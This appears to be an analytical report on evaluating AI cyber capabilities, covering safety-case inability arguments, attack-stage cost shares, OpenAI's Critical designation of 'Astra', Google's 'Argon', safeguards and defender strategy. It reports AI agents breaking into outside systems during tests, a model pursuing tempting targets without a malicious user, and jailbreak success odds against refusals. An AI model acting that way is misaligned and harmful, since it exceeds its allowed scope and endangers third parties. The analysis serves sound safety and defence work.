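While a model is below a threshold, its developer's main argument for releasing it is that it can't do enough harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) lays out this argument so that others can check it. The template is for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a risk is acceptable. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones. The developer identifies the ways a model could cause harm, derives test tasks from each, defines the test conditions and shows that the model's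 results stay below the level of concern.

If a model can't complete a stage that an attack needs, it can't carry out that attack alone. This reasoning doesn't cover cases where the model has help or where the attack can succeed without that stage.

A person could supply the missing skill. Suppose an attack requires ten tasks, and a model always succeeds at nine but has a 2% success rate at the tenth. It completes 2% of its attacks alone, but all of them with a partner who can always do the tenth task. The inability argument then depends on whether such partners are scarce or expensive, which no test of the model can show.

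A stage's share of an attack's cost roughly indicates how much a model's failure at that stage would hinder an attacker. In Google DeepMind's survey, installation accounts for about 3% of the cost of an average attack, so paying someone to do it would be a minor expense unless the skill is very rare. Weaponisation accounts for about 36%, so an attacker whose model can't do it still faces a large expense. Evaluators can test the effect of a failure directly by having an expert complete that stage, then letting the model continue.

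Tools can also make up for a skill the model lacks. A model that writes poor network scanners can use a good existing one, as the agents in ARTEX do. Google tries to account for this by testing models with the scaffolding and computing power that people would probably add. An attacker could also use a second model for the difficult stage. Evaluators rarely test such pairs, although RAND's retest included a case where one agent benefited from another's progress.

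Finally, the attacker may be able to skip the stage. Astra's 52% success rate on Irregular's evasion tasks suggests that it might struggle on a closely monitored network, but nobody monitors Pellow's network. An intruder with a purchased password may not need an exploit. A useful inability argument therefore has to address a goal, such as stealing Pellow's lens designs, and show that the model doesn't make any route to that goal much easier.

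The argument was fairly strong for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which failed most of the medium and hard challenges across all four skills. An attacker would have had to make up for nearly everything the model lacked. The argument is much weaker for a model that lacks only one skill.

Evaluation results also go out of date as models improve. Google sets an alert threshold just below the real one, to warn that a model may reach the real one before the next assessment. If a developer waits six months between assessments, and the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, that length will grow about 2.4-fold between assessments. The alert would then have to go off at around 40% of the task length that causes concern.

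### The decision on Astra

OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time in February 2026. On 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, describes how OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

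OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the company's caution by citing both the early evidence on Astra and a test in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning.

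The public evidence fits the exploit condition best. Besides its attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, Astra found previously unknown flaws in several other products during OpenAI's and Irregular's tests. But these results cover only a handful of products, and the threshold requires "many" hardened critical systems.

OpenAI's plain-language summary is also looser than the threshold. In it, OpenAI describes "well-protected" systems where the threshold specifies hardened ones, says that no person has to guide "each step" where the threshold rules out human intervention, and assumes that the model has "the right tools and access". The published results make the designation reasonable, but they don't prove that Astra met the threshold exactly as written.

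Proof is probably too much to ask. Suppose safeguards cost a developer *c* in delays and lost business, and releasing a Critical model without them would cause harm worth *m*. If *p* is the probability that the model is Critical, the safeguards are worth applying when:

*p* × *m* > *c*

If the harm would be 20 times the cost of the safeguards, a 5% probability of that harm is enough to justify them. This is also the best argument for acting on a "cannot rule out" finding, as OpenAI did in August. A developer that says this should still give a rough probability, because the phrase could mean 2% or 60%.

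The designation required stronger safeguards before release, and OpenAI released the model after judging that it had them. This kind of threshold gives a developer less reason to dispute an alarming test result, but it makes testing the safeguards as important as testing the model.

In those tests, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried eight would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other defences, including misuse classifiers and closer monitoring of high-risk accounts. An attacker would also usually need many forbidden answers, but a trick that works once might keep working. The most useful figure would be how often skilled testers got enough help to finish an attack stage with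 every safeguard on.

OpenAI also had to consider whether Astra could cause harm without a malicious user, so it placed tempting targets in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident. Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none, with both models' safeguards set to monitor without intervening. OpenAI has since cautioned that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. Because harm might not require a malicious user, OpenAI requires safeguards for Astra even inside the company. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases of a model that reaches its cyber threshold, although it has separate rules for AI research and misalignment.

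### The decision on Argon

Google announced Argon at the end of September 2026 and gave it first to selected defenders. Raluca Ada Popa co-wrote both the bottleneck framework and the company's account of the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

According to a summary quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" the cyber threshold. In 2025, Google DeepMind used a separate phrase for models that may have already reached the threshold, "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (critical capability level), and promised to apply safeguards to them.

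Read literally, "approaching" adds little, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold, which signals that a model may soon reach the real one. But the same summary describes a significant step up in capability and new safeguards in response, so Google probably thought that Argon was close enough to the threshold to need similar treatment. It would be easier to hold the company to that judgement if it had used its own 2025 phrase.

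The statement also does not mean that Argon is as capable as Astra. Google's threshold concerns how much a model helps attackers, and a model could help them a lot without being able to develop exploits for many hardened systems by itself. Such a model might reach Google's threshold even though OpenAI would rate it only High.

Some of the evidence on Argon is broken down roughly by attack stage. Wiz, a security company, had the model probe live websites without seeing their source code. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Argon did better than Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber at mapping what was exposed, finding vulnerabilities and demonstrating them. These tasks all come early in an attack, and the comparison with an older model shows progress without showing how far Argon is from a threshold.

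Google's rules require it to write a safety case for a model at the threshold, and an internal body must accept the remaining risk before release. Low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, may skip the full assessment if that body approves. Google plans to give trusted defenders and its own teams a version of Argon without cyber guardrails, and later to offer paying customers a version with them.

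Frontier Risk criticises Google for saying little about who makes these decisions. Google's framework does not explain who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree, and it provides for outside experts only "as needed". Anthropic has at least said it will seek external review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions. thezvi sees a wider move towards overall judgements based on many tests, and such judgements work only if the people making them take safety seriously.

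Stage-level results could make those judgements easier to check. Google could publish, for each stage, the share of the work it thinks Argon can do and the saving that would bring the model to the threshold. Outside experts could then dispute a particular estimate instead of the whole decision.

### What "hardened" means

Both of OpenAI's Critical conditions depend on the meaning of "hardened". Three organisations have reported on Astra's attacks against hardened targets, but they tested different things. Irregular concluded in September that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while OpenAI reported that Astra had broken into a hardened browser. In December, AISI reported that two Astra models had taken over a hardened network.

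| Who reported it | Target | Protections the model got past | What made it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A browser and an operating system | The browser's sandbox; the limits on an ordinary user's account | The first browser version lacked some normal protections, but Astra later adapted its exploit to the official release |
| Irregular | Real products, including a browser's JavaScript engine | The engine's own defences | Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox |
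| AISI | A simulated company network | Separate systems for each department, protected administrators' accounts and endpoint protection | No security team; a router mistake; some Windows protections switched off |

Hardening a product means making its code and settings difficult to exploit. Hardening a network also means limiting what an intruder can do with one compromised computer or password. A model could be good at attacking one and poor at attacking the other, so Irregular's result does not contradict AISI's. For example, an attacker who can't escape a browser's sandbox may still take over a company's network through badly protected accounts.

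Zero Energy is better evidence for OpenAI's whole-attack condition than for its exploit condition. Zero Energy is a simulation, and the exploit condition specifies "real-world" systems, while the whole-attack condition requires only hardened targets. AISI gave the models a goal but no plan for reaching it, and they worked out their own. However, it is debatable whether their methods were "novel", and the network was only partly hardened because nobody was monitoring it.

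Developers could replace the word "hardened" with a checklist of the updates, protections, monitoring and starting access in each test. It would be even better to define the word by human effort, for example by calling a target hardened only if a skilled team would need at least 30 working days to break in. Evaluators could then apply the same standard to a browser and a company network. Timing or estimating the team's work would be expensive, but everyone who used the word would mean the same minimum difficulty.

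### Choosing safeguards by stage

Stage-level results can also show which kinds of help to block. Suppose an unrestricted model makes every stage of an average attack ten times cheaper. Based on the cost shares in Google DeepMind's survey, the whole attack would still be 7.8 times cheaper if the developer blocked all help with installation, but only 2.4 times cheaper if it blocked all help with weaponisation. A developer that can enforce only a few restrictions well should apply them to the most expensive stages.

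The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers write detailed scenarios that name the attacker, the techniques and the kill chain stages, then use them to test whether their safeguards would stop the attack. These tests could reveal, for example, that a model refuses to write malware but will disguise malware that somebody else wrote.

Defenders need help with many of the same stages as attackers. A security team may have to build an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, so blocking exploit development for everyone would hurt the people trying to fix flaws. Google says that Argon found a critical flaw in hospital software that earlier frontier models had missed.

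OpenAI and Google have responded by restricting access according to who the user is as well as what they request. OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and plans to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program. Everyone else gets a more restricted model, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may interrupt even work that has nothing to do with security. A company like Pellow probably won't qualify for special access, so it will benefit mainly through its software suppliers.

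Restrictions on users fail if someone steals the model, because the thief can remove its safeguards. Google recommends protecting models at its cyber threshold against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but not against the most capable states. It accepts that such states may want these models, but argues that automated defence and society's adaptation would limit the damage. The evidence so far is not encouraging, because many organisations take days or weeks to install an available patch. Google could strengthen its argument by stating how quickly organisations would need to install patches for the argument to hold.

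### What defenders can do with the results

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that defenders use stage-level results to find gaps in their protection, imitate AI-assisted attackers in exercises, and measure a defence by how much it raises the cost of an attack.

A company can find gaps by looking for attack stages that used to protect it because they were difficult. Pellow left a patch uninstalled for two months. That was less dangerous when turning a patch into an exploit took scarce expertise, but Astra's results on recent V8 flaws suggest that some exploits no longer need it. Pellow should therefore prioritise faster patching. It should also prioritise changing default passwords and dividing up its network, which were the best protection in Alias Robotics' contests. Monitoring is also worth considering while AI agents remain noisy, though this may not last.

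The cost an attacker faces gives a way to compare these options. In the earlier Pellow example, each attempt cost $2,000 without AI and $200 with an agent, and half of all attempts succeeded. Two possible defences would have these effects:

| Defence | Cost added per success, no AI | Cost added per success, agent |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the chance that an attempt succeeds | $4,000 | $400 |
| Adding nine percentage points to the chance of getting caught in each attempt, for an attacker with $100,000 to lose | $18,000 | $18,000 |
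| The same, for an attacker with $5,000 to lose | $900 | $900 |

Defences that only force attackers to try again lose most of their value when each attempt takes little effort. Defences that expose the attacker remain useful, but only against people with something to lose. Against a criminal whom no court can reach, Pellow would need a defence that closes the route entirely. The figures are invented, and real defences often both expose attackers and force them to try again, since an analyst who spots an intruder can also remove them.

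A company could measure the effect of a new defence on a test copy of its network. The number of alerts, and how soon they came, would matter more than the increase in the attacker's costs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and every run succeeded. If a defence cut the model's success rate to a quarter, each success would cost about $670, but hardly any attacker would be put off by an extra $500.

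Exercises could provide those figures. Security teams already hire people to imitate known hacking groups, and an agent could do the same more cheaply and more often. The company would instruct the agent to stay hidden and would record the stage it had reached when the first alert appeared. It would then repeat the exercise after each change to its defences. The company would need either special access to a capable model or an open-weight model, because a model with ordinary safeguards might refuse. It would also have to contain the agent, because AISI's and OpenAI's agents have both attacked outsiders during tests.

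There is little public evidence that any company has chosen its defences this way. Google DeepMind has used stage-level costs to estimate how well its own safeguards would work, but those safeguards protect a model rather than a network. AISI found weaknesses by having models attack its own cloud test environment, and Wiz uses Argon to scan public infrastructure for dangerous exposures and fix them. Both are useful for finding flaws, but neither involved using a stage-level score to choose a different defence.

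An insurer could test whether stage-level costs help small companies choose better defences. It might give 40 small clients the same security budget, with half choosing defences from ordinary advice and half from stage-level costs. It would then run the same agent against a copy of each network and compare the number of successes, their cost and the alerts they caused. At $168 a run, three runs on each network would cost about $20,000. If the two groups did equally well, small companies could keep using the ordinary advice, which is much easier to follow.
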